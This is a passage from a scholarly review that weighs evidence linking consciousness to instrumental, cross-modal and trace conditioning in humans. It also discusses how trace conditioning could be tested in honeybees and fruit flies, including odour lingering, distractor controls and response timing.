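Instrumental conditioning is therefore a reasonable fourth ability for the list, with two reservations. First, one of the 2021 study's two experiments used a trace version, so awareness may have helped partly by bridging the gap in time, which trace conditioning already tests. Second, a rat's spinal cord can learn avoidance after it has been disconnected from the brain. If that counts as instrumental conditioning, an animal's success at the simplest forms is very weak evidence that it is conscious, however much healthy people depend on awareness to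 learn them.

### Linking what people see with what they hear

The evidence on cross-modal learning starts with the McGurk effect, an illusion in which watching a speaker's lips form one syllable changes which syllable the viewer hears. Palmer and Ramsey (2012), in *The function of consciousness in multisensory integration*, hid the lips with flash suppression, in which patterns flashed to one eye keep the viewer from noticing an image shown to the other. The illusion vanished, and they concluded that information from one sense can cross to another only if the person consciously perceives it.

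This is weaker support for Birch's claim than it seems. In the McGurk effect, people combine two signals that arrive together, without learning anything. Someone might be unable to combine a sound with lip movements they don't consciously see, and still learn over many trials that the two go together.

Palmer and Ramsey's other three experiments did involve learning. People heard speech while two hidden pairs of lips moved, only one of which matched the sound. A target then appeared beside either the matching lips or the others. Whether people recognised the target better beside the matching lips or beside the others depended on where targets usually appeared, so they had learned a regularity about lips they never saw. This fits the proposed principle, because they heard the speech, but fits less well with the finding that people cannot adjust to masked arrows.

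To test whether consciousness is needed at all, researchers have to hide both stimuli. Faivre, Mudrik and colleagues (2014), in *Multisensory Integration in Complete Unawareness*, presented a written digit and a spoken digit that were either the same or different, such as a written 6 with a spoken "eight". A written letter and a spoken letter followed, and people judged whether the letters matched. If people had unconsciously registered that the digits matched, they should have been quicker to say that the letters matched too.

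In the experiment that hid both digits from 21 students, matching digits sped up judgements of matching letters by about 59 milliseconds, but mismatching digits had no reliable effect on judgements of mismatching letters. When the students consciously perceived the digits, the speed-up was about 312 milliseconds for matching letters and 232 for mismatching ones.

All 21 had first practised with digits they could see and hear. Another 22 people skipped the practice and never perceived the digits consciously. They showed no effect, and the Bayes factors favoured a true absence by more than four to one. Faivre and colleagues suggest that people may need consciousness to set up a way of comparing the stimuli, but can then use it unconsciously. This helps Birch, because his case depends on consciousness assisting learning. The participants had learned years ago that "six" goes with 6, so the experiment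 tested whether they could use an old link unconsciously, not whether they could form a new one.

Scott, Samaha and colleagues, in *Prevailing theories of consciousness are challenged by novel cross-modal associations*, did test new links between heard and seen words. For each of 60 volunteers, they shortened the display of a faint written word until the person said "guess" on six trials in a row, and turned down a recorded word until the person failed to make it out on six in a row. They then played names at that volume, paired with professions shown for that long, such as "Mike" with "pianist" and "Paul" with "banker". Immediately afterwards, the volunteer heard one of the names and saw one of the professions, both clearly, and had to say quickly whether the profession was creative.

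People responded slightly more slowly when the name and the profession had gone together, with a Bayes factor of about 6. Scott and colleagues explain that a learned hint can slow people down, rather than speed them up, if it comes early enough for them to start suppressing the response it suggests. They had found the same slowing, of about 14 milliseconds, in an earlier version that used only sounds. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the earlier result.

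Birch objects that some volunteers may have consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name, just as someone who hears a murmur through a wall is conscious of the murmur but can't report the word. Scott and colleagues repeated the analysis after excluding every trial on which people thought they had heard or seen a word, even a wrong one, and the result held. That does not answer the objection, because people wouldn't report a murmur as a word, so those trials would have stayed in the analysis.

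Their last experiment meets Birch's objection best. They replaced the names with sequences of tones and the professions with rows of symbols, asked on each trial whether people had heard any tones at all, and discarded the trials on which people said yes. Someone who had heard a vague sound would presumably have mentioned it. But the Bayes factor fell to about 2, which is the weakest evidence from any version of the experiment and too low to settle anything.

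If the result is right anyway, it would contradict theories on which only conscious information can pass between the senses. It would not contradict the facilitation hypothesis, on which consciousness only makes the learning easier, and Scott and colleagues allow for that. They tried to measure this benefit by running the name experiment with words people could easily see and hear. This time they found no effect of the pairings, but the Bayes factor was inconclusive. People answered faster and made more mistakes, probably because they were trying to anticipate the profession from the name. It seems obvious that in ordinary life people learn such pairs better when they notice them, but nobody has shown it here under matched conditions. The sleepers who linked tones with smells are another hint that some cross-modal learning may not need waking consciousness.

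### How masking can mislead

Masking studies often use weak signals or small samples, either of which can make consciousness look more important than it is. They also often count people as unaware when they aren't, which can make it look less important.

The facilitation hypothesis concerns the effect of consciousness when all else stays fixed, but in Travers and colleagues' first experiment the visible arrows lasted about twelve times as long as the masked ones. If signal strength alone explained the difference in learning, learning should improve smoothly as the arrow lasts longer, with no jump at the point where people begin to see it. And if the experimenters kept the arrow at one duration at which people only sometimes see it, people should learn as much from the trials on which they missed it as from those on which they saw it.

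One remedy is to sort the trials by whether people report seeing the arrow. This isn't perfect, because people may have been more alert on the trials when they saw it. Another remedy is to add a faint but visible arrow that affects response times no more than the masked one does. If people adjusted to the faint arrow but not to the masked one, signal strength would be a poor explanation for the difference.

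Faivre and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison, at least for sight. They showed the written digit for 30 milliseconds in both conditions and hid it only by replacing the blank screens immediately before and after it with masks. To hide the spoken digit, they had to lower the volume. They argue that signal strength can't explain why the unconscious effects were so much smaller, because hiding both digits reduced the effect no more than hiding one. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real reduction. The 59-millisecond effect could plausibly have been anything from 0 to 118 milliseconds.

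The second fault comes from choosing an "unaware" group after the fact. In *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) discuss a procedure in which researchers infer unaware learning from people who fail to report what they saw. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* notes that among people who deny seeing a stimulus, some are much better than others at guessing what it was.

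Regression to the mean makes this worse. Suppose volunteers average 60% on a test of whether they can identify a masked picture, where guessing gives 50%, and half the variation in their scores is luck. An experimenter who keeps only those who scored 50% will expect them to be guessing, but their true accuracy will average about 55%, halfway between their score and the group's average. This error is easy to make on a short test, because someone whose true accuracy is 60% will get half or fewer right in 24 trials about one time in five.

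Testing the selected group again would reveal this, because their scores would rise above chance. One design therefore uses the first test to select people and a second to measure them. Scott and colleagues instead avoided selection by adjusting the stimulus for each person and checking awareness on every trial. Their starting point was a little risky, because someone who notices a word on a quarter of trials still has an 18% chance of missing six in a row. The later checks helped to correct this, and in the main cross-modal experiment people reported a hidden word on fewer than 1% of trials.

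Travers and colleagues cite work by Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks showing that excluding the people who saw the cue isn't enough to rule out awareness, because some aware people can go undetected. Many earlier reports that people adjust to masked cues relied on such exclusions. Faivre and colleagues also excluded volunteers who scored above 65%, but only in the experiments that hid one digit. They excluded nobody from the experiment that hid both, so this problem doesn't explain their main result. It also can't explain why people failed to learn from masked arrows or symbols, since a few undetected aware people would have made learning more likely.

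Failures have a different weakness, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect. In the first arrow experiment, if people had stopped following the masked arrows altogether in the misleading block, as they seem to have done with visible ones, the arrows' effect would have dropped by about 19 milliseconds. The reported statistics imply a drop of about 1.5 milliseconds, give or take 9. That rules out a complete adjustment, but people could have adjusted about half as much without the experiment detecting it. A wide margin of error or a Bayes factor close to 1 is a sign of this problem. Researchers can guard against it by deciding in advance the smallest effect that would matter and testing enough people, over enough trials, to detect it.

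### How strong each link is

Rapid reversal has a moderately strong link to consciousness. In two experiments, people adjusted to visible arrows but not to masked ones, and any undetected awareness of the masked arrows would have made this difference smaller. But the experiments were small, the visible arrows were much stronger signals, and people showed only that they could stop trusting a cue, not that they could learn its opposite. The results support counting fast reversal as a marker, provided the tester counts how many trials it takes.

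The evidence that people fail to learn without awareness is now stronger for instrumental conditioning than for reversal learning, because researchers repeated the instrumental conditioning test with stricter checks and a plan fixed in advance. But instrumental conditioning is less useful for deciding which animals are conscious, since very simple nervous systems are capable of a similar kind of learning.

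Of the three kinds of learning, cross-modal learning has the weakest link to awareness. Palmer and Ramsey's illusion doesn't involve learning, Faivre and colleagues tested associations that people already had, and Scott and colleagues found some sign that people can form new ones unconsciously. Birch's judgement that the evidence is inconclusive still seems right. A bee that recognises by touch what it has only seen should add little to the case that it is conscious until someone compares how quickly people learn a new association between sight and sound with and without conscious perception, at similar signal strengths.

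## Testing trace conditioning in bees

Honeybees can learn that an odour predicts sugar even when several seconds of clean air separate the two. But nobody has clearly shown that they also learn when the sugar will come, as the people in the eyeblink experiments learned when to blink.

### The proboscis procedure

A honeybee sticks out its tongue, or proboscis, when sugar water touches its antennae. Researchers use this reflex in place of the blink used in human experiments. They harness the bee in a tube, blow a pulse of odour over it and then give it sugar. A bee that has learned the link extends its proboscis at the odour alone. *Octopamine and tyramine dynamics predict learning rate phenotypes during associative conditioning* reports that some bees need only a few pairings and remember them for days, while others learn slowly or not at all.

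Szyszka, Demmler and colleagues (2011), in *Mind the Gap*, used this procedure to study trace conditioning. They caught foraging bees, chilled them on ice until they stopped moving, fixed them in plastic tubes, fed them until they were full and left them overnight. The next day they kept only the bees that extended the proboscis when sugar touched an antenna. In the main comparison, each bee had six training trials, ten minutes apart. In the trace version, bees received a half-second pulse of odour, then 4.5 seconds of clean air, then three seconds of sugar. In the delay version, the odour lasted six seconds, so it was still present when the sugar arrived. The sugar came five seconds after the odour began in both versions.

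Among the 110 bees on the trace version, the share that responded to the odour rose to about 33% after the first trial and stayed there. Among the 93 on the delay version, it reached about 72%. Half an hour after training, 39% of the trace group and 70% of the delay group responded. More training may not close the gap. In *Trace conditioning in insects*, Dylla, Galili and colleagues (2013) cite an experiment with up to 19 trials in which trace conditioning still lagged behind delay conditioning.

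A plateau of 33% could mean that a third of the bees learned well, or that most learned a little and responded occasionally. A tester should record each bee's responses, because the group average can't distinguish these two cases and Birch also wants to compare individuals.

Some bees learned after a single pairing. Half an hour later, they responded more to the trained odour than to a new one, so the sugar had not simply made them more likely to respond to any smell. Szyszka and colleagues contrast this with trace eyeblink conditioning in mammals, which they say takes several hundred trials. Bees may learn quickly because foragers spend their days finding food by scent, but the difference in speed is also a reason to doubt that bees and mammals learn in the same way.

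These experiments give little sign that trace and delay conditioning are different kinds of learning for a bee. Bees trained either way responded about equally to odours similar to the trained one, which suggests that they remembered the same smell. Whatever the interval between odour and sugar, they also remembered the link about as well after a day as after 15 minutes. Szyszka and colleagues nevertheless suspect that trace conditioning is less reflexive, partly because experience can lengthen the gap over which bees can learn. Dylla and colleagues, who include Szyszka, think the behaviour suggests a continuous transition between delay and trace conditioning. If they are right, bees may have no equivalent of the sharp contrast that Clark and Squire reported in humans.

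### Choosing the gap

Szyszka and colleagues tested how long a gap bees can bridge by training separate groups with sugar that started between 0 and 15 seconds after a half-second odour began. When odour and sugar started together, 69% of the bees responded to the odour 15 minutes after training. The share fell as the interval grew. Bees still learned when the sugar started six seconds after the odour began, leaving a gap of 5.5 seconds, but not when it started after 10 or 15 seconds. In a group that received the odour six seconds after the sugar, no bee responded to the odour.

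The limit seems to depend on the time since the odour started rather than the time since it stopped. Bees learned across a gap of 4.5 seconds when the odour had lasted half a second, but not when it had lasted six seconds. Making the odour last longer so that bees notice it may therefore make the task harder.

Learning across a short gap between odour and sugar can help bees learn across a longer one. After one trial with a five-second gap, bees could learn a different odour in one trial with a ten-second gap. Bees did not learn from the ten-second trial if it was their first, or if their earlier trial had presented odour and sugar together. Szyszka and colleagues say this resembles an effect of attention, but it might have a simpler cause, such as a memory of the odour that fades more slowly after practice.

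These results leave a fairly narrow range of suitable timings. The gap should be longer than about a second, because the nerve cells that carry odour signals into the brain keep responding briefly after the odour has gone. If the tester also wants to know whether bees time their responses, the sugar should come late enough to distinguish a well-timed response from a prompt one. Bees usually respond within about two seconds of smelling a trained odour, so an interval of five or six seconds is about right for bees with no previous training.

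The time between trials also needs to be much longer than the gap between odour and sugar. Otherwise a bee can't easily tell whether sugar goes with the odour before it or the odour after it. Szyszka and colleagues allowed ten minutes, which is ample. They also moved each bee in front of the apparatus 15 or 20 seconds before the odour. If that wait is always the same, a bee could time the sugar from the moment it was moved, so a tester interested in timing should vary the wait at random.

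### Lingering odour and visual signals

The most serious fault in these experiments is odour that stays in the apparatus. Many odours are sticky, and if some is still in the air when the sugar arrives, the researchers are unknowingly running delay conditioning with a faint smell. Dylla and colleagues list three ways to detect this. Researchers can measure the vapour in front of the animal with a photoionisation detector, record from its olfactory nerve cells to see when the response to the odour ends, or give a control group the odour and the sugar far apart in time. The control animals may also learn the link if the odour lingers until the sugar arrives.

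Szyszka and colleagues used the first two checks and sucked air away from behind the bee. The detector showed that each pulse ended sharply, and the nerve cells' initial response ended within about a second. The bees also did not learn at all after a six-second odour. If residue had been bridging the gap, they should have learned better after this odour than after a half-second one, because a longer odour should leave more residue.

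Experimenters can avoid the problem by using visual signals, which they can switch off completely. In the early 1930s, according to Dylla and colleagues, Opfinger showed that free-flying honeybees learned the colour they saw while approaching food better than the one they saw while drinking. Later work found that learning declines as the interval lengthens, in much the same way for colours as for odours.

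*How bumblebees manage conflicting information seen on arrival and departure from flowers* (Guiraud, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is sometimes counted as visual trace conditioning. The experimenters fixed eight small feeders in front of a computer screen, which showed a horizontal or vertical bar behind each feeder. For each bee, one orientation marked sugar and the other bitter quinine. Once the bee had landed, it was probably too close to the screen to see the bar, so the signal had in effect ended before the sugar began. For 24 of the 53 bees, the experimenters switched the rewarded bar to the other orientation during the visit. These bees learned more slowly but ended up choosing as accurately as the rest.

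The switched group helps answer the objection that bees may have glimpsed the screen while feeding, which Guiraud and colleagues admit is possible. Any bee in that group that glimpsed the screen would have seen the wrong bar, yet these bees still learned the right one. The experiment is weaker as a test of trace conditioning, because each bee decided when to land and drink, and the gap between signal and reward may have been a fraction of a second. The bees also had to choose where to land, so they were learning which action brought a reward as well as which signal predicted it. A cleaner version would turn the bar off as the bee lands and let the sugar flow a few seconds later.

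### Whether bees learn when the sugar will come

Only what Birch calls full trace conditioning, which includes learning the timing, matches the eyeblink results. An unaware volunteer who had learned that the tone predicted a puff, but not when, could have looked like someone who had learned nothing. The results therefore don't show that people need awareness for partial trace conditioning, which is learning the link without the timing. The fact that sleepers linked tones with smells suggests that they may not. In 2020 Birch found no evidence that bees learn the interval.

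In partial trace conditioning, the animal responds as soon as the signal starts, while in full trace conditioning its responses cluster around the time when the important event is due. Most bee experiments score only whether the bee responds, which cannot distinguish the two kinds. Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), in *Trace conditioning*, a review of work on invertebrates, propose using the delay between the signal and the response to tell them apart.

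A tester could train one group of bees with sugar three seconds after an odour starts and another with sugar after six, then give both groups the odour without sugar and film them for 15 seconds. If the bees have learned the interval, responses should peak at around three seconds in the first group and six in the second. If both groups peak early and at the same time, they have shown only partial trace conditioning. The tester should check the spread of response times as well as the average, because a group in which half the bees respond after one second and half after eleven also averages six. Pavlov's dogs passed a similar test, salivating later when they had learned to expect food after a longer interval.

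By this standard, the bees in *Mind the Gap* showed only partial trace conditioning. They extended the proboscis about 2 seconds after the odour began, which was before the sugar was due but later than the 1.3 seconds for bees that had received odour and sugar together. Dylla and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the bees had learned something about timing. Szyszka and colleagues had given a more cautious explanation, that animals respond more slowly when an association is weak or a task is hard. This fits better, because bees trained with longer gaps did not respond later than bees trained with shorter ones, as Dylla and colleagues acknowledge.

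Rivi and colleagues say that *Analysis of fast calcium dynamics of honey bee olfactory coding* (Paoli, Wystrach and colleagues, 2024) clearly demonstrated that responses came when the sugar was due, both in a model of the bee's brain and in the bees' proboscis extensions. The study's results do not support the claim about proboscis extensions.

Paoli and colleagues recorded from the olfactory nerve cells of eight bees and fed the recordings into a simple model of the mushroom bodies, the paired structures in which insects store many learned associations. They trained the model with a five-second odour and a reward that began two seconds after the odour ended. The model's learned response came after the odour, at around the time of the expected reward. They then trained real bees in the same way and tested them an hour later. The bees learned weakly and did not clearly distinguish the trained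 odour from a new one. Those that responded did so no later than bees trained with sugar that arrived while the odour was still present. Paoli and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicted the model.

Timing did have an effect in delay conditioning, where odour and sugar overlapped. Bees that had received sugar one second after odour onset extended the proboscis earlier, and at more consistent times, than bees that had received it after four seconds. This is evidence that the time of a reward can affect the time of a response in delay conditioning, but the bee may not need to keep track of time to do this. The brain activity an odour causes changes from moment to moment, and a bee could learn to respond to whichever pattern was present when the sugar came.

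The trace version was also too hard to be a fair test. The sugar came seven seconds after the start of a long odour, longer than the six seconds that untrained bees could manage in *Mind the Gap*. Bees that have barely learned to link the odour with sugar can't be expected to show that they know when the sugar will come. Nobody seems to have run a fairer test, with a short odour, an interval that bees can learn, and several groups trained with different intervals.

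Early responses would not prove that bees don't know how long the interval is. A bee loses almost nothing by extending its proboscis too soon, whereas a person who blinks too soon has an open eye when the air puff arrives. Rivi and colleagues suggest that an animal may know when an event is coming and still respond at once because the event matters so much. They propose training pond snails repeatedly with a weaker unpleasant stimulus to reveal any knowledge of timing. The equivalent for bees might be dilute sugar. A tester could also withhold the sugar from bees that respond too early, but that would add instrumental conditioning to the task.

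Other experiments suggest that some bees can time intervals of this length. *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* (Davidson, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Boisvert and Sherry (2006) in which bumblebees learned to expect a reward after 6, 12 or 36 seconds, as shown by when they extended the proboscis. This is the most encouraging result for full trace conditioning because it involves the same response and similar intervals. But learning how long to wait for a reward is different from learning that a brief signal, now gone, predicts one. Craig and colleagues (2014) later found no evidence of such timing in free-flying honeybees. The species and methods differed, so both results may be right.

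Davidson and colleagues tested whether bumblebees can tell how long a light stays on. The bees chose between two flashing yellow circles, one marking sugar and the other quinine. In the first experiment, one circle's flashes lasted five times as long as the other's, for example 2.5 seconds against half a second. In unrewarded tests, 16 of 20 bees chose correctly more than half the time. The circle with longer flashes also gave more light overall, so in the second experiment both circles were lit for half of each cycle, one in long flashes and one in short ones. There, 17 of 21 bees chose correctly more than half the time. The effect was modest, and the fitted models imply about 62% correct choices in the first experiment and 58% in the second.

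Davidson and colleagues conclude that the bees probably used duration in both experiments, because total light could not help in the second and the number of flashes could not help in the first. But the two experiments used different bees, so the first group could have learned about total light and the second about how often the circles flashed. Testing the same bees on both tasks, without retraining them in between, would help to show whether they use duration. Even if bees can judge the length of a flash, they might be unable to time an empty gap.

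### Distracting bees during the gap

A distracting task prevented trace conditioning in people but left delay conditioning intact. Rivi and colleagues cite *Serotonergic-dependent awareness is required for trace conditioning in honeybees* (Macri and colleagues, 2025) for similar evidence from honeybees. According to Bee-ing Human, a project website hosted by Newcastle University, the researchers stroked bees with a feather or briefly flashed a light between the start of the odour and the start of the sugar. The bees failed to learn in the trace version but learned normally in the delay version. Distractors during the gap also impair trace learning in fruit flies.

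Rivi and colleagues describe this result accurately. Droege and colleagues consider this pattern a better sign of consciousness than simply learning across a gap. The project's researchers go further, drawing on *A cognitive account of trace conditioning in insects*, a 2023 review by Paoli, Macri and Giurfa, to infer that bees use a form of conscious attention. Their inference depends on the philosophical view that attention is the gateway to consciousness, which the experiment did not test.

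The pattern also has simpler explanations. In the delay version, the odour is still there after the feather or the flash, so a distracted bee gets a second chance to smell it that it doesn't get in the trace version. Delay conditioning is also easier for bees, so they may still learn it despite a distractor that weakens both kinds of learning equally. A tester could make the comparison fairer by weakening the odour in the delay version until undistracted bees learn both versions about equally well.

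An earlier result is harder to fit in. Szyszka and colleagues gave some bees a pulse of a second odour, citral, during the gap, two seconds before the sugar. These bees learned the link between the first odour and the sugar better than bees that had only clean air in the gap, even though the citral was irrelevant to that link and might have been expected to distract them. Szyszka and colleagues suggest that the citral made the sugar more noticeable. Dylla and colleagues suggest that it distinguished the gap from the background and so helped bees connect what came before the gap with what came after.

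So an extra event during the gap does not always act as a distractor. Perhaps a touch or a flash draws attention away from smells, while another smell keeps it there. Or the feather and the flash may have startled the bees, or replaced the odour as the signal for sugar because they came closer to it in time. A tester could check whether they replaced the odour by presenting the feather or the flash alone after training and seeing whether the bees extend the proboscis. To check for startle, the tester could present the same distractor just before the odour. If the distractor works by interrupting the bee's memory of the smell, it should impair learning much less there.

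## Testing trace conditioning in fruit flies

Fruit flies can learn across longer gaps than bees, and researchers can switch specific nerve cells on or off to find out how they do it. Distraction during the gap impairs this learning, as it does in bees. Some researchers have compared the brain activity behind this learning with a leading theory of human consciousness, but the flies' behaviour only weakly supports that comparison.

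### Learning that an odour comes before a shock

Researchers usually train fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) in groups. They blow an odour over the flies and give them electric shocks, then put them in a T-shaped maze where they can choose between that odour and either another odour or clean air. If the flies have learned, most of them avoid the odour that came before the shocks.

Galili and Tanimoto (2011), in *Olfactory trace conditioning in Drosophila*, adapted this procedure to include a gap. In her doctoral thesis, Galili explains that earlier experiments on flies had not ruled out odour lingering in the apparatus. She therefore tested whether flies could learn from the residue, and chose an odour whose residue they couldn't learn from. Flies trained with that odour learned even when the shock came 15 seconds after the odour had ended. A single trial could produce some trace conditioning.

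Flies learned more slowly with trace conditioning than with delay conditioning but eventually reached the same level, whereas bees never did. The flies' two kinds of memory also faded at similar rates. When Galili tested the flies with odours other than the trained one, both groups avoided them almost equally. She concludes that the flies remember the same smell either way, but that in trace conditioning the memory is fainter by the time the shock arrives.

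The chemistry of trace conditioning and of conditioning with overlapping odour and shock looks less alike. Shuai, Hu and colleagues (2011), in *Distinct molecular underpinnings of Drosophila olfactory trace conditioning*, studied Rutabaga, an enzyme thought to respond most strongly when signals from the odour and the shock reach a nerve cell together. Flies need Rutabaga to learn normally when odour and shock overlap, but not for trace conditioning. Blocking Rac, a protein that speeds up forgetting, improved trace conditioning but made no difference when odour and shock overlapped.

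The Rac result may only reflect how hard the task is. Dylla and colleagues point out that blocking Rac also improved delay conditioning when the odour was so weak that flies learned poorly. But in *Compromising Tyrosine Hydroxylase Function Extends and Blunts the Temporal Profile of Reinforcement* (2025), researchers punished flies by activating a dopamine neuron with light, and found that interfering with the enzyme that makes dopamine made the flies better at trace conditioning and worse at delay conditioning. Difficulty can't easily explain this, because both should have got worse if trace conditioning were just a harder version of the same task.

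Even so, a chemical difference doesn't show that only one kind of learning involves consciousness. The 2025 study describes its result as a change in how the effect of punishment depends on timing, so a single process that can work across longer or shorter delays might account for both kinds.

Flies seem to hold the memory of an odour across the gap in or near the mushroom bodies. Flies without a certain dopamine receptor could not learn across the gap, and Shuai and colleagues restored the ability by restoring the receptor in the mushroom bodies alone. It is less clear how the memory is held there. Nerve cells take in calcium when they are active, so researchers use calcium to track their activity. *Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells* reports that calcium in the mushroom bodies' Kenyon cells is back to its resting level when the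 shock arrives. *Calcium in Kenyon Cell Somata as a Substrate for an Olfactory Sensory* suggests that calcium in the cell bodies may still carry the memory.

Fly larvae can learn across a gap too. *High-throughput automated methods for classical and operant conditioning of Drosophila larvae* used light to activate the larvae's smell neurons, so no odour could linger. Larvae became less attracted to this artificial smell when an artificial punishment came more than five seconds after the smell ended. Anyone who doubts that larvae are conscious may therefore give trace conditioning less weight, but Birch's approach does not allow testers to assume in advance which animals are conscious.

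### Using colours to get a clean gap

A light, unlike an odour, goes out at once. In *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence*, Vogt, Yarali and Tanimoto (2015) put 30 to 40 flies at a time on a transparent floor and lit it from below, alternately green and blue. Each colour lasted 15 seconds, and they paired one of them with three brief shocks. After eight rounds, they lit two quarters of the floor green and two blue, and filmed where the flies went.

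The flies avoided the punished colour even when it had gone out about 4, 11 or 19 seconds before the first shock, but less strongly as the gap grew. They learned nothing with gaps of 34 or 49 seconds. When the colour came some time after the shocks, the flies usually moved towards it in the test, perhaps because it had become a sign of relief. So flies learn something about the order of events as well as about which events go together. But the test, a choice between two colours a minute after training, can't show whether they learned how long the gap was.

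### Flying in a virtual arena

The most detailed study is Grover, Chen and colleagues' *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila* (2022). They glued each fly to a pin, hung it inside a small sphere and projected images almost all the way around it. A camera measured the beat of each wing. A tethered fly that tries to turn beats one wing more widely than the other, so a computer could use this difference to move the images as if the fly were turning.

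During training, the fly saw an upright T or an inverted T straight ahead for ten seconds. One shape was paired with heat from an infrared laser, which warmed the fly's body from 25 to 35 °C within half a second. The other shape was never paired with heat. In the delay version, the heat came at the end of the shape's display and stopped when the shape disappeared. In the trace versions, the heat came 5 to 40 seconds after the shape disappeared.

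A minute after the seventh training trial, the fly saw both shapes, on opposite sides, and for 20 seconds could turn towards either. Its score was the time it spent facing the safe shape minus the time facing the punished one, divided by the total of the two. A fly that faced the safe shape for 12 seconds and the punished one for 4 would score 0.5, and a fly with no preference would score 0. Grover and colleagues left out flies that faced the shapes for less than half the test.

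With 40 flies in each group, they found that flies learned in the delay version and in trace versions with gaps of up to about 20 seconds. This limit is close to the one Vogt and colleagues found with colours, although the two experiments used different punishments and one tested flies in groups. Flies learned nothing from the shape alone, the heat alone, or when the heat came before the shape.

### Distracting flies with air

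Grover and colleagues then gave flies half-second puffs of air during training, too gentle to change their course. The puffs came before the shape appeared, while it was visible, after it disappeared and after the heat. Their timing was the same in every version of the task, and only the timing of the heat changed. The puffs impaired trace conditioning but not delay conditioning.

Grover and colleagues tested whether the flies had learned to treat the puff, rather than the shape, as the signal for heat. They gave trained flies a puff from one side and found that the flies didn't learn to turn away from it. A single puff in the gap impaired trace conditioning, but puffs at other times had no significant effect.

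Another possibility is that delay conditioning survives because it is stronger. The same objection applies to the experiment in which bees were distracted with a feather or a flash. When Grover and colleagues made the puffs twice as strong, long or frequent, delay conditioning held up and trace conditioning got worse. They also gave some flies fewer training trials, and delay conditioning still resisted the puffs. This control is useful, but the comparison is fair only if the shorter training made delay conditioning about as weak as trace conditioning.

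In a final control, the researchers replaced the puffs with a simulated sound. They bred flies whose hearing neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, so that red light activated the neurons if the flies' food included a chemical the protein needs. Activating these neurons impaired trace conditioning but not delay conditioning, so the effect does not depend on air blowing on the fly or on the fly seeing the distractor.

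None of these controls removes the most basic difference between the two tasks, which is that delay conditioning has no gap in which to interrupt the fly. Because the puffs came at fixed times, the puff that fell in the gap in the trace version came after the heat in the delay version, when the fly had already experienced the shape and heat together. Making the puffs stronger doesn't change that. The experiment therefore shows that some process must continue in the fly during the gap and that a puff can disturb it, but not that delay conditioning would resist the puffs if it also required the fly to remember the shape.

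### How the fly brain bridges the gap

Grover and colleagues tested which parts of the brain flies need for conditioning. They gave different groups of neurons a gene that stops them from firing, and switched it on in adulthood by warming the flies for two days. Both kinds of conditioning failed when they silenced the R2/R4m ring neurons, which belong to the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the central complex. Silencing other ring neurons, or neurons in the mushroom bodies, had no significant effect.

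This is surprising, because the mushroom bodies are the best-known site of learning in the fly and seem to be essential for trace conditioning with odours. Vogt and colleagues note that flies also use the mushroom bodies to learn which colour comes with a shock, so the difference is not simply between smell and sight. Flies may have more than one way to bridge the gap between two stimuli, depending on what they have to remember.

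Grover and colleagues next recorded calcium in the ring neurons while flies were learning. Early in training, activity faded quickly after the shape disappeared. Over seven trials of trace conditioning, it lasted longer, and its fluctuations sped up from about one every two seconds to two per second. Air puffs made the activity fade faster and its fluctuations speed up more slowly. In delay conditioning, training did not make the activity last longer after the shape disappeared.

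They report that these changes correlated strongly with learning, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because each fly could take the shape test only once. The researchers therefore matched recordings from some flies with test scores from others that had reached the same stage of training. Almost anything that increases over seven trials would correlate with learning in such an analysis. The analysis can't show that the flies with the most persistent activity learned best.

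The experiments that manipulated neurons directly are more convincing. A group of dopamine neurons called PPM3 sends signals to the ellipsoid body, and flies could not learn either version when these neurons were silenced. When Grover and colleagues activated them with light instead of heating the fly, the fly learned to avoid the shape, with or without a gap. Activating dopamine neurons that send signals to the mushroom bodies did not have this effect.

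Reducing the dopamine receptor Dop1R1 in the ring neurons made flies poor at both kinds of conditioning. Reducing Dop2R, another dopamine receptor, made them poor only at trace conditioning, and training no longer prolonged the activity of their ring neurons. This is the best evidence that the persistent activity helps flies link the two stimuli across the gap, although the recordings came from only five flies with each receptor reduced.

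Mammals need the hippocampus for trace conditioning in addition to the brain areas they use for delay conditioning. Flies seem to use the same ring neurons for both, but the two kinds of learning depend differently on a receptor in those neurons. This is compatible with trace conditioning being special, but it could also be ordinary learning with a longer-lasting memory of the signal.

### Whether a brain signal can count as timing

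Grover and colleagues' flies learned which shape predicted heat, but the test came a minute later and did not measure a response timed to the expected heat. The shape test by itself therefore shows only partial trace conditioning, not the full form that Birch has in mind.

The dopamine neurons may contain the missing information. *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons*, a 2026 preprint by Choi, Srinivasan and Grover, reports that after several trials of trace conditioning, PPM3 dopamine neurons became active during the gap, before the heat arrived. This activity tracked when the flies should have expected the heat. The same neurons became less active when expected heat failed to come and more active when it was stronger than expected. This resembles how dopamine neurons in mammals signal the difference between what an animal expected and what it got.

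Arguably, this should count as full trace conditioning. Birch asks for timing because it shows that the animal has learned the interval, and a brain signal can show that too. The flies also had little chance to show this learning in their behaviour, because during training the shape stayed fixed in front of them and they could do nothing to avoid the heat. A person who knew exactly when a shock was coming but could not prevent it might also do nothing at that moment.

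A timed dopamine signal in one group of neurons shows that the fly brain can store the interval, but not that the fly can use this information. Many parts of an animal's body keep time without the animal being able to act on it. Good timing isn't by itself a sign of consciousness either, since Clark and Squire's unaware volunteers managed it in delay conditioning. The signal therefore doesn't show whether the fly has the ability that Birch links to consciousness.

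A fairer test would measure when flies respond. As with bees, researchers could train groups of flies with different gaps between the shape and the heat, then show the shape without heat and check whether the flies trained with longer gaps change their wingbeats later.

### What distraction shows about consciousness

In a press release from the researchers' university, *Flies Possess More Sophisticated Cognitive Abilities than Previously Known*, Aguilera (2022) credits flies with attention, working memory and "conscious awareness-like capabilities". In the study itself, Grover and colleagues write more cautiously that the way signals converge in the central complex is "evocative of" the broadcasting network in global workspace theory, which Jean-Pierre Changeux, one of the researchers, helped to develop.

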